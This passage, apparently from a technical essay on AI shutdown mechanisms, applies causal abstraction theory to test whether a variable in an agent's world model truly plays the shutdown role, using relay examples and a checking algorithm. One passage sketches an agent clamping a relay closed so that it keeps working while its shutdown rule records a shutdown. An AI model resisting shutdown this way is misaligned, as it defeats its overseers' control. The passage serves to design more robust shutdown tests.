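Requiring a uniform transformation makes rare faults count. Suppose the wire from the button can break, and let $F=1$ mean that it has. The candidate for shutdown is a relay with the equation $R=B(1-F)$, and the agent is active when the relay has not opened, so $A=1-R$. If the world model gives a broken wire probability zero, the three-variable role model is an exact transformation of it. It is not a uniform transformation, because pressing the button when $F=1$ leaves the agent running, which happens in no context of the role model. The stricter, uniform standard is better for a safety rule. The designers can still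 tolerate broken wires, but they must then either include the fault in the role model or state that they are excluding those contexts.

Uniformity does not exclude the toaster example. Beckers and Halpern write that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, but with the constant map they chose, each still is. If $\tau_U$ sends every context of the toaster to the one context of the button model that produces the chosen state, the equation holds throughout. They later introduce, for another reason, the requirement that excludes this case: every state of the high-level model must be the translation of some low-level state.

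### Computing the intervention map from the state map

A uniform transformation still lets the tester choose $\omega$ freely, and a bad choice can hide a missing cause. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which one variable copies another with a model in which the two are independent. In the warehouse example, suppose the role model contains the clause $S=B$, but in the world model someone has removed the wire, so $B$ and $S$ have separate causes. The state map leaves both variables unchanged. The tester may intervene on the world model in only two ways, by pressing the button and shutting the agent down by hand, or by releasing the button and restarting the agent by hand. If $\omega$ translates these as "press the button" and "release the button", the two models' outcomes always agree, and the world model passes the test even though its button has no effect on shutdown.

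The fault lies in the translation. If $\tau$ changes neither variable, then setting both variables should translate into setting both variables. Beckers and Halpern therefore compute $\omega$ from $\tau$. For a low-level intervention $X\leftarrow x$, collect all the low-level states in which $X$ has the value $x$, whether or not the equations would ever produce them. Call this set $\mathrm{Rst}(x)$, for "restriction", and translate each state in it with $\tau$. If the resulting set consists of all the high-level states in which some variables $Y$ have the values $y$, then

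$$\omega_\tau(X\leftarrow x)=(Y\leftarrow y)\qquad\text{because}\qquad \tau\big(\mathrm{Rst}(x)\big)=\mathrm{Rst}(y).$$

At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this equation. If none does, the low-level intervention has no translation.

In this example, the agent has two supply lines, with $X_1=1$ if line 1 is dead and $X_2=1$ if line 2 is dead. The agent loses power only if both are dead, so the state map is $S=X_1X_2$. The table shows how each intervention translates.

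| Intervention on the lines | Low-level states $(X_1,X_2)$ that remain possible | Values of $S$ among them | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0 and 1 | no intervention |
| $X_1\leftarrow 0$ | (0,0), (0,1) | 0 | $S\leftarrow 0$ |
| $X_1\leftarrow 1$ | (1,0), (1,1) | 0 and 1 | no intervention |
| $X_1\leftarrow 1,\ X_2\leftarrow 0$ | (1,0) | 0 | $S\leftarrow 0$ |
| $X_1\leftarrow 1,\ X_2\leftarrow 1$ | (1,1) | 1 | $S\leftarrow 1$ |

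Keeping one line alive is enough to prevent shutdown, so it translates into setting $S$ to 0. Cutting one line leaves every value of $S$ possible, so it translates into doing nothing. If the high-level variable were instead the number of dead lines, cutting line 1 would leave the values 1 and 2 possible. The intervention would then have no translation, because these are neither a single value nor the full range.

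Another counterexample concerns role models that contain more than the world model does. Beckers and Halpern add a switch to a high-level model and let $\tau$ always translate into states where the switch is on. The high-level model's behavior when the switch is off then has no effect on the match. The clause about successors could go untested in the same way. If a world model represents no successors, $\tau$ can translate every state into one where $K=0$ and $A'=0$, so the equation $A'=K(1-S)$ holds whatever the value of $S$. Requiring $\tau$ to be surjective prevents this, because every state of the role model must then have a counterpart in the world model.

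Surjectivity also rules out defining shutdown as the state in which no job is running, if the job table used in that definition also determines the activity variable. No state of the world model would then translate into $S=1$ together with $A=1$, so we can reject the definition without running an intervention.

These changes define a *τ-abstraction*. The state map must be surjective. Some surjective map $\tau_U$ between contexts must satisfy the equation above, with $\omega_\tau$ in place of a freely chosen $\omega$. The interventions allowed on the role model must be exactly the translations of those allowed on the world model. The dead button example now fails because shutting the agent down by hand no longer counts as pressing the button.

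### Strong and constructive abstraction

Under τ-abstraction, the tester can still leave out inconvenient interventions. *Strong abstraction* removes this freedom by requiring that every intervention on the role model be the translation of some intervention on the world model, and that the two routes agree for every intervention on the world model that has a translation.

Requiring every high-level intervention to be available excludes variables that cannot be set separately. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, described only by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Making the whole upper half black also makes at least 2,500 pixels in the left half black. No low-level intervention amounts to setting just one of the counts.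 A shutdown variable that overlapped with the activity variable in this way would be of little use, because the role model distinguishes them by what happens when each is set alone.

The demand about low-level interventions can be too strict. In another example from the same paper, the low-level model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since velocity and height could take any value, so $\omega_\tau$ translates it into doing nothing. But doubling the mass of an object that weighs 1 kilogram and moves at 1 metre per second doubles its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule, so the energy model is not a strong abstraction. It becomes a τ-abstraction if one allows only interventions that set all three low-level variables together.

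The two supply lines have the same problem if one of them can fail alone. Suppose first that pressing the button kills both lines and nothing else does, so that $X_1=B$ and $X_2=B$. Cutting line 1 by hand then makes no difference to $S$, which still depends on whether line 2 dies, so the translation "do nothing" is correct. Now suppose that a fault can also kill line 2. If the fault occurs and nobody presses the button, the agent is running on line 1 alone, and cutting line 1 shuts it down. The translation "do nothing" is then wrong, so the match fails, although "both lines are dead" still looks like a good description of shutdown. Allowing only interventions that set both lines restores the match.

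*Constructive abstraction* adds a condition on the form of $\tau$. One must be able to divide the low-level variables into separate groups $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, one for each high-level variable, and a possibly empty group of leftovers, such that

$$\tau=(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n),\qquad Y_k=\tau_k(Z_k).$$

Each high-level variable then depends only on its own group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, break such a map into three operations. The first discards the leftover variables, which is legitimate under conditions that Rubenstein and colleagues worked out. The second merges each group into a single variable. The third merges values that don't need to be distinguished. In the warehouse, this could mean ignoring the status lamp, treating the ten computer lines as one variable, and reducing its many voltage combinations to "cut" and "not cut".

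Beckers and Halpern define constructive abstraction as strong abstraction with this extra condition, and they count the averages of Rubenstein and colleagues among its instances. Taken literally, their definition excludes averages. If an intervention fixes only one of several numbers, their average can still take any value, so $\omega_\tau$ translates the intervention into doing nothing, even though it usually changes the average. The definition gives the intended results only if interventions set whole groups of variables at a time, as in Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem. A test for shutdown should adopt that restriction.

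### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions", but they had no proof. If they were right, any strong match would already meet the requirement for separate groups, so adding that requirement would not rule out any strong matches.

A model with a pointer is some evidence that they were wrong. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ record whether machine 1 and machine 2 have halted. The world model copies these facts into a register with two slots, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and a variable $\sigma$ determines which slot belongs to which machine. If $\sigma=0$, slot 1 contains the entry for machine 1 and slot 2 contains the entry for machine 2. If $\sigma=1$, the entries are swapped. The high-level model contains $X_1$ and $X_2$ together with $Z_1=X_1$ and $Z_2=X_2$, where $Z_1$ is the entry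 for machine 1 and $Z_2$ the entry for machine 2, whichever slots they are in. It has no variables for the slots themselves. The state map uses $\sigma$ to find the right slot for each machine.

This satisfies the definition of strong abstraction. Setting slot 1 alone has no translation, because the slot might hold either machine's entry. Setting $\sigma$ to 0 and slot 1 to some value translates into setting $Z_1$ to that value, and the rest of the high-level model responds as it should. Setting $\sigma$ alone correctly translates into doing nothing, because each entry moves to the other slot and the lookup follows it. Setting both slots to the same value translates into setting $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ to that value. Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. But $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both depend on $\sigma$ and on both slots, so their groups of low-level variables overlap. No other division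 of the five variables works, because any slot assigned to machine 1 will contain machine 2's entry when $\sigma$ changes.

A condition that excludes pointers could save the conjecture, but it would be a substantial restriction for learned world models, because a model that tracks many similar objects may well store them in interchangeable places. Requiring separate groups therefore has a real drawback, and a shutdown test with this requirement needs some way to deal with pointers.

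### Shutdowns that change a rule

All the definitions so far assume that an intervention sets a variable to a constant, but a real shutdown may instead change the rule that determines the variable. Suppose a controller gives the agent's computer a power budget equal to its demand, which ranges from 100 to 900 watts. To shut the agent down, the staff change the controller so that it sets the budget to one per cent of demand. The budget still varies, from 1 to 9 watts, but the computer needs at least 10 watts to run anything.

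Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) extend τ-abstraction to such cases in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*. A soft intervention replaces the equation for a variable with another function of the same parents, while a hard intervention sets the variable to a constant. They adapt the computation of $\omega$ by collecting every state in which the variable has a value that the new function can produce. In the warehouse, these are the states with a budget from 1 to 9 watts. If $\tau$ translates every budget below 10 watts into $S=1$, the soft intervention on the controller translates into the hard intervention $S\leftarrow 1$. A role model with only two values for shutdown can therefore represent a shutdown that never sets any low-level variable to a constant.

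Difficulties arise when the intervention on the role model is also soft. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, the low-level model contains whole numbers, the high-level model records only whether each number is even, and the first two numbers are never both odd. A soft intervention sets the third number to the sum of the first two. We can translate this into the high-level model as either "the third is even if the first two have the same parity" or "the third is even if the first two are both even". These rules differ only when the first two numbers are both odd, which never happens, so no context can distinguish them.

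The authors resolve the ambiguity by requiring agreement for every setting of the endogenous variables, including settings that no context produces. Write $F^i$ for the equations of the low-level model after intervention $i$, and $G^{\omega(i)}$ for those of the high-level model after its translation. The condition is

$$\tau\big(F^{i}(x,u)\big)=G^{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x),\tau_U(u)\big)\qquad\text{for every state } x \text{ and context } u.$$

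If the first two numbers are both 1, their sum is even, so only the rule about equal parity still holds. The added strictness matters in practice for a shutdown rule, because two rules that agree in every situation the designers have modelled could still disagree once a new input allows a combination that was previously impossible.

Massidda and colleagues also show how to compute the high-level rule. Their method takes the values of the high-level variables, finds low-level values that translate into them, applies the changed low-level equations, and translates the result back. Their example is a circuit that adds two bits and stores the sum in two more bits, which the high-level model merges into one number $Y_3=Y_1+Y_2$. Fixing the last bit of the sum at 1 gives the rule $Y_3=2Y_1Y_2+1$, so 0 plus 0 yields 1, and 1 plus 1 yields 3. The tester therefore does not always have to forbid interventions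 on part of a group. Such an intervention can correspond to a change of rule in the high-level model, provided that the model contains the variables the new rule depends on.

### Variables spread over the same parts

Geiger and colleagues also define interventionals, which are operations that turn an old equation into a new one. Unlike a soft intervention, which discards the old equation, an interventional can keep part of it. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number and leaves the other digits to the original equation. A tester can then treat each digit as a variable, even though the model stores them all in one place.

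Arbitrary changes of this sort would behave too differently from setting a variable to be compared with it. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider only collections of interventionals that share two properties with ordinary interventions: operations on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later operation on a variable overrides an earlier one on the same variable. Fixing digits satisfies both. Reversing the output of a yes-or-no equation violates the second, because doing it twice restores the original equation.

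Constructive abstraction does not allow two high-level variables to draw on the same low-level variables. A lossless change of variables, called a bijective translation, removes this limitation. In a small example, a 20-degree rotation turns two binary inputs into two real numbers, each a mixture of both inputs. Overwriting either number therefore disturbs the information about both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back gives an equivalent model in which each input's information has its own variable, and these variables can then be grouped in the usual way. A bijective translation is provably always an exact transformation.

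This also works for the pointer. If we replace the two slots with "the entry for machine 1" and "the entry for machine 2" and keep $\sigma$ as a separate variable, we lose no information. In the new variables, each entry forms its own group, $\sigma$ is a leftover, and the abstraction is constructive. A shutdown test can therefore still require separate groups if it lets the tester redescribe the world model first. However, this gives the tester more maps to choose from, and so more chances to find a meaningless match.

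### A standard for the shutdown role

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, place these notions in one scheme using category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. They distinguish the definitions by the direction in which they translate questions between the models. An upward abstraction, such as an exact transformation, starts from a concrete low-level intervention, such as cutting line 1, and looks for its high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level question, such as what happens if someone sets $S$, and assigns to it a question about the low-level model. Constructive abstraction is usually presented in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that it is more fundamentally downward. To set $S$, one sets all the variables in its group. The awkward case of a single dead line never arises because no question about the role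 model translates to it.

Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which every equation of the high-level model must correspond to a specific part of the low-level model. A tester who found such a match could identify the mechanism by which a press causes a shutdown, rather than just observing that shutdown follows a press. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real examples meet this condition, so it seems premature to require it of a shutdown event. They also report that researchers do not agree on which notion suits which situation. For shutdown, the tester has to choose based on what the role is meant to exclude.

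Only interventions distinguish shutdown from the button press and from inactivity, so a tester must be able to set these three variables independently, at least within the world model. Constructive abstraction guarantees this because each of the three has its own group of low-level variables. An exact or uniform transformation does not guarantee it, and a τ-abstraction may allow only interventions that set several of the three together.

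The requirement that groups be separate is also easiest to meet when the role has a single unknown variable. The designers have already located the groups for $B$ and $A$, so they need to find only one more group and a function $\tau_S$ that reads its state. If the world model records the halt order in one of two slots, both slots and the pointer can go into that group. Overlap is a problem only if the same slots also hold the record of the agent's activity, and in that case a change of variables may separate the two records. Overlap would be more common in roles with several unknown variables.

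A suitable standard for the three-variable role is therefore

$$\tau=(\tau_B,\tau_S,\tau_A),\qquad \tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big),$$

for every context $u$ and every intervention $i$ that sets one or more whole groups, with $\tau_B$ and $\tau_A$ fixed in advance and both $\tau$ and $\tau_U$ surjective. If the shutdown works by changing a rule, the soft version of the condition takes its place.

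The restriction to whole groups leaves out interventions on the leftover variables. If the wire from the button is a leftover variable, and the designers want the match to hold even if an intruder cuts it, they must add cutting the wire to the set of allowed interventions. Since $\omega_\tau$ translates that intervention into doing nothing, the match will then hold only if pressing the button still shuts the agent down by some other path.

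## Running the exact check on a small world model

If a world model has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, a program can decide whether a state map meets the standard. It tries every allowed intervention in every context, computes the result by both routes and checks whether the two results match.

```
Given: world model, role model, state map τ, allowed interventions

 1  if some state of the role model is not τ(v) for any state v: reject τ
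 2  for each context u of the world model:
 3      find τ_U(u), the corresponding context of the role model
 4  for each allowed intervention i on the world model:
 5      j = ω_τ(i), the translation of i
 6      if i has no translation: list i separately and take the next one
 7      for each context u:
 8          low  = τ(state of the world model in u after i)
 9          high = state of the role model in τ_U(u) after j
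10          if low ≠ high: record (i, u, low, high)
11  if some intervention on the role model never came up as j: reject τ
12  accept τ if line 10 recorded nothing
```

Line 3 needs no search when the role model begins with $B=U$, because the button's position gives the value of $U$ when nobody intervenes. Line 11 detects whether the tester has left out a question that the role model can be used to answer, such as what happens when someone sets $S$ by hand.

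*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives a similar loop. For each pair of variable sets in the high-level model, it intervenes on one set, observes the other, and records a distance instead of the pass or failure that the program above records. Before the loop, a quick test that uses only the arrows of the causal graph rejects any map that reverses the direction of causation. In a shutdown test, this would rule out mapping shutdown to a lamp that lights up whenever the agent is idle, because the lamp is an effect of the agent's inactivity and shutdown must be a cause of that inactivity.

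### Two relays side by side

Suppose the agent draws its current over two parallel paths, with a relay in each. A press opens both relays, and the agent stops only if both are open. Let $P=1$ mean that someone has pressed the button (the letter stood for a pulled plug in the fuller role model), and let $R_1=1$ and $R_2=1$ mean that the first and second relay are open. The world model is

$$P=U,\qquad R_1=P,\qquad R_2=P,\qquad A=1-R_1R_2.$$

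The role model has three variables, $B=U$, $S=B$ and $A=1-S$. The anchors are easy to map, since $B$ is read from $P$ and the two activity variables correspond. We still need to determine how to read $S$ from the candidate realizer, the pair $(R_1,R_2)$. The pair has four states, each of which can stand for $S=0$ or $S=1$, so there are $2^4=16$ possible value maps.

A cautious tester might only press and release the button. That gives three interventions (leave $P$ alone, set it to 0, set it to 1) in two contexts, or six comparisons. In all six, the relays are either both closed or both open, so a map passes if it assigns $S=0$ to "both closed" and $S=1$ to "both open". Twelve of the 16 maps fail. The other four differ only in the value of $S$ they assign to states in which one relay is open and the other closed. Pressing the button never produces such a state, and a year of records from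 a working warehouse wouldn't contain one either.

The tester can now intervene on any of the four variables. The program can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes $3^4=81$ interventions and, with two contexts, 162 comparisons. For example, when somebody presses and the tester holds relay 1 closed, the world model gives $P=1$, $R_1=0$, $R_2=1$, $A=1$, so the agent keeps running on the first path. If $S$ means "both relays are open", this state translates into $B=1$, $S=0$, $A=1$. Holding one relay closed rules out $S=1$, so the intervention translates into $S\leftarrow 0$, and the role model gives the same values.

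If $S$ means "at least one relay is open", the same state translates into 1, 1, 1. Holding relay 1 closed leaves both values of $S$ possible, so the translation is "no intervention", and the role model gives 1, 1, 0. The comparison fails. The full run gives these totals:

| $S=1$ means | $S$ when only relay 1 is open | $S$ when only relay 2 is open | Failures in 162 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
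| both relays are open (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| relay 1 is open | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| relay 2 is open | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| at least one relay is open (OR) | 1 | 1 | 24 |

Only the AND map passes the check. All 27 interventions on the role model are translations of low-level interventions, and $S$ has its own group of low-level variables, so the AND map is a constructive abstraction. The OR map fails whenever the relays differ and no intervention sets the agent's activity. The triples below give the values of $B$, $S$ and $A$, in that order.

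| Relays set by hand | Button | World model, translated | Role model | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1\leftarrow 0$ | down | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| $R_2\leftarrow 0$ | down | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| $R_1\leftarrow 1$ | up | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| $R_2\leftarrow 1$ | up | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| $R_1\leftarrow 0,\ R_2\leftarrow 1$ | up or down | $B$, 1, 1 | $B$, 1, 0 | 6 |
| $R_1\leftarrow 1,\ R_2\leftarrow 0$ | up or down | $B$, 1, 1 | $B$, 1, 0 | 6 |

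The first four rows count three cases each because the button can be down in three ways: somebody decides to press it and the tester leaves it alone, or the tester sets it to 1 in either context. It can also be up in three ways. Every row describes the same mistake of calling the agent shut down while it is still running on one path. Using the OR map in a shutdown rule would cause this mistake the first time a relay stuck.

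The result holds even if the tester must set both relays or neither. This restriction leaves 45 interventions and 90 comparisons. AND still passes all 90, OR fails 12, and each single-relay map, applied to the pair, fails 6.

The restriction to whole groups saves a great deal of work on larger models. Suppose forty supply lines replace the two relays. Even if each line is only dead or live, there are $3^{42}$ interventions, about $1.1\times10^{20}$, and at a billion comparisons a second the program would need almost 7,000 years to check one map. If it sets all forty lines or none, it needs about five and a half hours. Random sampling is a poor substitute. Only 9 of the relay model's 81 interventions translate into $S\leftarrow 1$, because both relays must be set open. With forty lines, a sampler that leaves each line alone, sets it dead or sets it live with equal chance would force a shutdown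 about once in $10^{19}$ tries, so it would almost never test the clause that shutdown stops the agent.

### Two relays in series

In another warehouse, a press opens relay 1, the opening of relay 1 makes relay 2 open, and relay 2 cuts the agent's current. Let $W_1=1$ and $W_2=1$ mean that the relays are open:

$$P=U,\qquad W_1=P,\qquad W_2=W_1,\qquad A=1-W_2.$$

There is no strong abstraction from this model to the role model with the anchors in place, even though most people would say that this agent has a good shutdown mechanism. As before, four ways of reading $S$ from the relays are consistent with the undisturbed system, and each fails 18 of the 162 comparisons. Here is one failure for each, again with triples for $B$, $S$ and $A$.

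| $S=1$ means | Intervention | Button | World model, translated | Role model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relay 1 is open | $W_2\leftarrow 1$ | up | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| relay 2 is open | $W_1\leftarrow 1$ | up | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| both are open | $W_1\leftarrow 1$ | up | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| at least one is open | $W_1\leftarrow 0$ | down | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All four fail for the same reason as the two supply lines did when one line could fail alone. The tester has set either a relay that the map does not use or just one of two relays that the map uses together, so the change translates to "no intervention" even though the agent's activity has changed.

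Strong abstraction also permits more elaborate maps, in which $S$ depends on the button and the activity as well as on the relays, but these don't help. It must be possible to set $S$ to 1 without setting $B$ or $A$, so some setting of the two relays must mean $S=1$ regardless of the button and the activity. The role model predicts that the agent stops when $S=1$, so relay 2 must be open in that setting.

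Suppose first that relay 1 is open too. If we hold the button up, fix the activity at either value, and open relay 1 by hand, relay 2 also opens, and the resulting state means $S=1$. With the button up, the role model gives $S=0$ unless the intervention translates into $S\leftarrow 1$. That translation requires "relay 1 open, relay 2 closed" to mean $S=1$ as well when the button is up. But then putting the relays in that state sets $S$ to 1 while the agent keeps running, which contradicts $A=1-S$. Now suppose relay 1 is closed in the chosen setting. If we hold the button up and open relay 2 by hand, the same reasoning requires "both open" to mean $S=1$ when the button is up, which leads to the same contradiction.

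An abstract example from Beckers and Halpern fails in this way too. Three independent binary variables feed two high-level variables, $Y_1=X_1\vee X_3$ and $Y_2=X_2\vee X_3$, where $\vee$ means "or". Setting $X_3$ to 0 leaves every high-level state possible, so it translates into doing nothing. But if each low-level variable is 0 with probability 1/2, the probability that both high-level variables are 0 is 1/8 without an intervention and 1/4 after $X_3\leftarrow 0$. Beckers and Halpern restore the match by allowing only interventions that include $X_3\leftarrow 0$, which excludes doing nothing. This repair would not suit a shutdown test, because the test would no longer check how the warehouse behaves on an ordinary day, when nobody intervenes.

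Partial settings cause more trouble in linear models. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves that a low-level intervention that represents setting a high-level variable must fix every low-level variable the high-level one depends on. In the parallel pair, fixing one relay closed was enough to determine $S$.

Less drastic repairs work for the series relays. If nobody may set relay 2, reading $S$ from relay 1 passes all 54 remaining comparisons. If nobody may set relay 1, reading $S$ from relay 2 also passes all 54. Each relay therefore plays the shutdown role under one of these restrictions, so by Lewis's standard "shutdown" names neither relay until the designers say which restriction they mean.

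In the full run, when $S$ reads relay 1, all 18 failures violate the clause that shutdown stops the agent, because relay 2 can be in a different state from relay 1. When $S$ reads relay 2, that clause always holds, and all 18 failures violate the clause that a press causes shutdown. If the designers treat the clauses about what shutdown stops as fixed and the clauses about its causes as optional, they should prefer relay 2. Adding a second cause of shutdown also favors relay 2. Suppose that pulling a technician's plug cuts the current at relay 2, so that $W_2=\max(W_1,T)$, where $T=1$ when the plug has been pulled, and that the role model contains the matching clause $S=\max(B,T)$. Pulling the plug stops the agent but leaves relay 1 closed. Relay 1 therefore fails the check even if nobody sets either relay, while relay 2 still passes as long as nobody sets relay 1.

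### When a variable can be left out

Two theorems by Rubenstein and colleagues explain why the restrictions work. Both are about marginalization, which means removing variables from a model while keeping its predictions about the rest.

One theorem allows a tester to remove any variable that has no effects within the model, even if people intervene on it. For example, the tester can remove a status lamp that affects no other variable. The translation of interventions deletes every reference to the removed variable, so "switch on the lamp and press the button" becomes "press the button". If the lamp affects only a camera, and the camera affects nothing, the tester can remove the camera first and then the lamp, because composing exact transformations gives another exact transformation.

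The other theorem covers variables that have effects but that no allowed intervention sets. In a model without loops, the tester deletes the variable's equation and substitutes its right-hand side wherever the variable appears in other equations. Removing relay 2 turns $A=1-W_2$ into $A=1-W_1$, and removing relay 1 turns $W_2=W_1$ into $W_2=P$. Both results are the role model with its variables renamed. A relay in the middle of a chain can therefore be left out safely only if no allowed intervention sets it.

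A relay's faults still matter after the relay is removed from the model. If relay 1 can jam, substitution turns the jam into an outside influence on relay 2, and the clause $S=B$ fails just as it did with the broken wire. If relay 1 had controlled two devices, the same fault would affect both, so the outside influences on them would no longer be independent. Rubenstein and colleagues allow for such dependence in their definition of a model and point out that the theorem would otherwise be false.

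Almost every physical mechanism has intermediate steps, so a test that allows interventions on all of them would reject almost every real shutdown event. Even the parallel relays lose their match if the world model includes the wire from the button, because an engineer could put a signal on the wire while the button is up. Whether strong abstraction holds without restrictions on interventions therefore depends on how finely the world model divides up the mechanism. If an agent learned more about its own wiring, its world model could lose the match even though nothing in the warehouse had changed.

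### Choosing the allowed interventions

Published definitions let the tester choose which interventions to check. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines consistency relative to whatever set of interventions the tester names. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) lets the tester keep only those that are "meaningful or relevant". For a shutdown rule, the sensible options are the interventions people can carry out, those the agent might bring about, or all of them.

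Rubenstein and colleagues give a simple example of interventions limited by what people can do. A room has two light bulbs and a window. Nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, but someone can unscrew either bulb. The model therefore allows setting either bulb, or both, to "off", but not to "on". The warehouse staff are in a similar position if relay 2 sits in a sealed cabinet. They can press the button and work on relay 1, but they can't set relay 2 by itself.

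Even this choice requires someone to decide which action counts as which intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to show how that decision can go wrong. Sofia claims that one quantity causes another, and she predicts that setting the effect to 5 will leave the cause unchanged. Omar does something that makes the effect 5, but the cause settles at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on the cause as well, and tells him to try again until the data match her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this way of interpreting actions, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every experiment. A tester in the warehouse could defend any candidate the same way. If the agent stopped when the candidate predicted it would keep running, the tester could claim that someone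 had also jolted the other relay.

They raise the same objection to causal abstraction in general. The map $\omega$ matches low-level interventions to high-level ones, but specifying which real actions carry out a low-level intervention requires a further model on a still lower level, and so on without end. They make an exception for neural networks, because a network is built as a causal model and setting an activation has a clear meaning. The same is true of a world model that runs as software, so all 81 interventions on the relay model are unambiguous inside the program. The difficulty returns if the result is meant to hold for the building. In that case, the designers should write down beforehand which action on which piece of hardware counts as $W_1\leftarrow 1$, and keep to the list when a comparison fails.

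The allowed set of interventions should include whatever the agent could cause, directly or through people and machines it influences, because the agent has the strongest reason to interfere. Suppose that $S$ reads relay 1, which passes the test as long as nobody sets relay 2, and that the agent can reach relay 2. When somebody presses the button, the agent clamps relay 2 closed. Relay 1 opens, the shutdown rule counts this as a shutdown, and the agent goes on working. Staff would never clamp relay 2, so a test limited to staff actions could not expose this flaw. However, the allowed set grows with the agent's abilities, so a list drawn up before a round of learning may be too short afterwards.

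Allowing every intervention avoids these judgements, but it rejects the series relays along with the useless candidates. Adding interventions can only make an exact check stricter, so a candidate that passes on the larger set also passes on the smaller one. This is not true of approximate matches, as a simulation by Zennaro and colleagues illustrates. They looked for the best abstraction between a detailed and a coarse model of lung cancer, using different sets of interventions, and then compared the winners on the effect of the environment. In the coarse model, the probability of cancer was 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655 for the three settings of the environment. The winner on a broad set, which covered every intervention with an effect on the outcome, gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. The winner on a narrower set, which only linked each variable to its direct causes, gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807. The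 average error was about 0.25 for the broad set and 0.15 for the narrow one, because the winner on the broad set was a compromise among many interventions, most of which were irrelevant to the effect of the environment.

The narrow set would not be enough to test for shutdown. Applied to the role model, it covers what a press does to $S$ and what $S$ does to the agent's activity, but it leaves out interventions that fix both the button and $S$. Fixing both is the most direct way to find out whether a press affects the agent by a route that bypasses shutdown, such as the bell that brings a guard to lock up the forklifts. The broad set includes these interventions.

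Some published examples exclude interventions for a less convincing reason. In one example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a transformation is exact partly because the allowed set leaves out two low-level interventions whose translation would be ambiguous. This is harmless in a mathematical illustration, but in a warehouse, a technician or the agent may still perform an intervention that has no clear translation.

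Designers can run the check on all interventions first, then use the recorded failures to decide which interventions to exclude. In all 18 failures for the series relays with $S$ read from relay 2, the intervention sets relay 1 to a state that disagrees with the button and leaves relay 2 alone. The designers can then ask who could make such an intervention. If only an engineer with a key could, the designers can exclude these interventions and report the match as conditional on the lock. If the agent could, they have found a way for it to block its own shutdown, and they need to improve the hardware rather than exclude the interventions.

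### A match that holds on too few inputs

The set of contexts can also be too small. Jørgensen's forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example. Its low-level model has two inputs. One affects the output through an intermediate variable, and the other has no effect. The tester considers only the cases where both inputs are 0 or both are 1. The high-level model is a chain from one input through one intermediate variable to one output.

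The natural map reads the high-level input from the active low-level input, the one that affects the output. A map that reads it from the idle input also passes Jørgensen's version of the condition, which requires the two models to agree under every intervention on the intermediate variable. But this second map makes the idle input look like the cause of the output. If the two inputs differ, the high-level model predicts the wrong result. When the active input is 1 and the idle input is 0, the output is 1, but the high-level model gives 0.

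Suppose the warehouse staff end each shift by pressing a red button and a green button together. The red button opens the two parallel relays, and the green one only records the time. Someone mistakenly picks the green button as the anchor $B$. If the tester considers only contexts in which both buttons are up or both are down, and sets only the relays and the activity, all 54 comparisons agree with AND as the shutdown map. Line 11 of the program would flag this test because it never sets $B$. But if the tester adds interventions that press or release both buttons together, line 11 no longer flags the test, and all 162 comparisons agree. A designer who trusted this result would wrongly expect the green button to stop the agent.

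Jørgensen rejects the reply that the high-level model is correct as long as the two inputs are always equal. He argues that interpretability researchers want to know how a computation works so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs, and that the high-level model is wrong about how this computation works even where its predictions are right. He thinks the puzzle has no easy fix and points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a source of mechanistic explanations.

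A commenter replied that some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable. For any finite list of inputs on which a match holds, one can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the match on a further one. Jørgensen agreed and said he had not expected causal abstraction to guarantee anything about new inputs. Another commenter defended explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, because networks do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones. This commenter thought the high-level model should explicitly include the condition that the inputs are equal. Jørgensen answered that the condition would make the model's predictions correct without making it a good explanation.

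Designers of a shutdown rule should at least require the explicit condition, but it would be hard to enforce because it fails the first time someone in an emergency presses only one button. Jørgensen's complaint about mechanism has a practical remedy if the tester can set each input separately. Releasing the green button while the red one stays down translates into $B\leftarrow 0$. The role model then predicts that the agent is running, but in the world model it has stopped, so the mistaken anchor fails. The allowed interventions should therefore include setting each anchor alone while holding every variable that normally moves with it in the opposite state.

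The remedy can't be used if the only inputs are recorded ones in which the buttons always moved together. Restricting a match to given inputs can also make it worthless on a larger scale, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network in this restricted sense.

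## Scoring a near match

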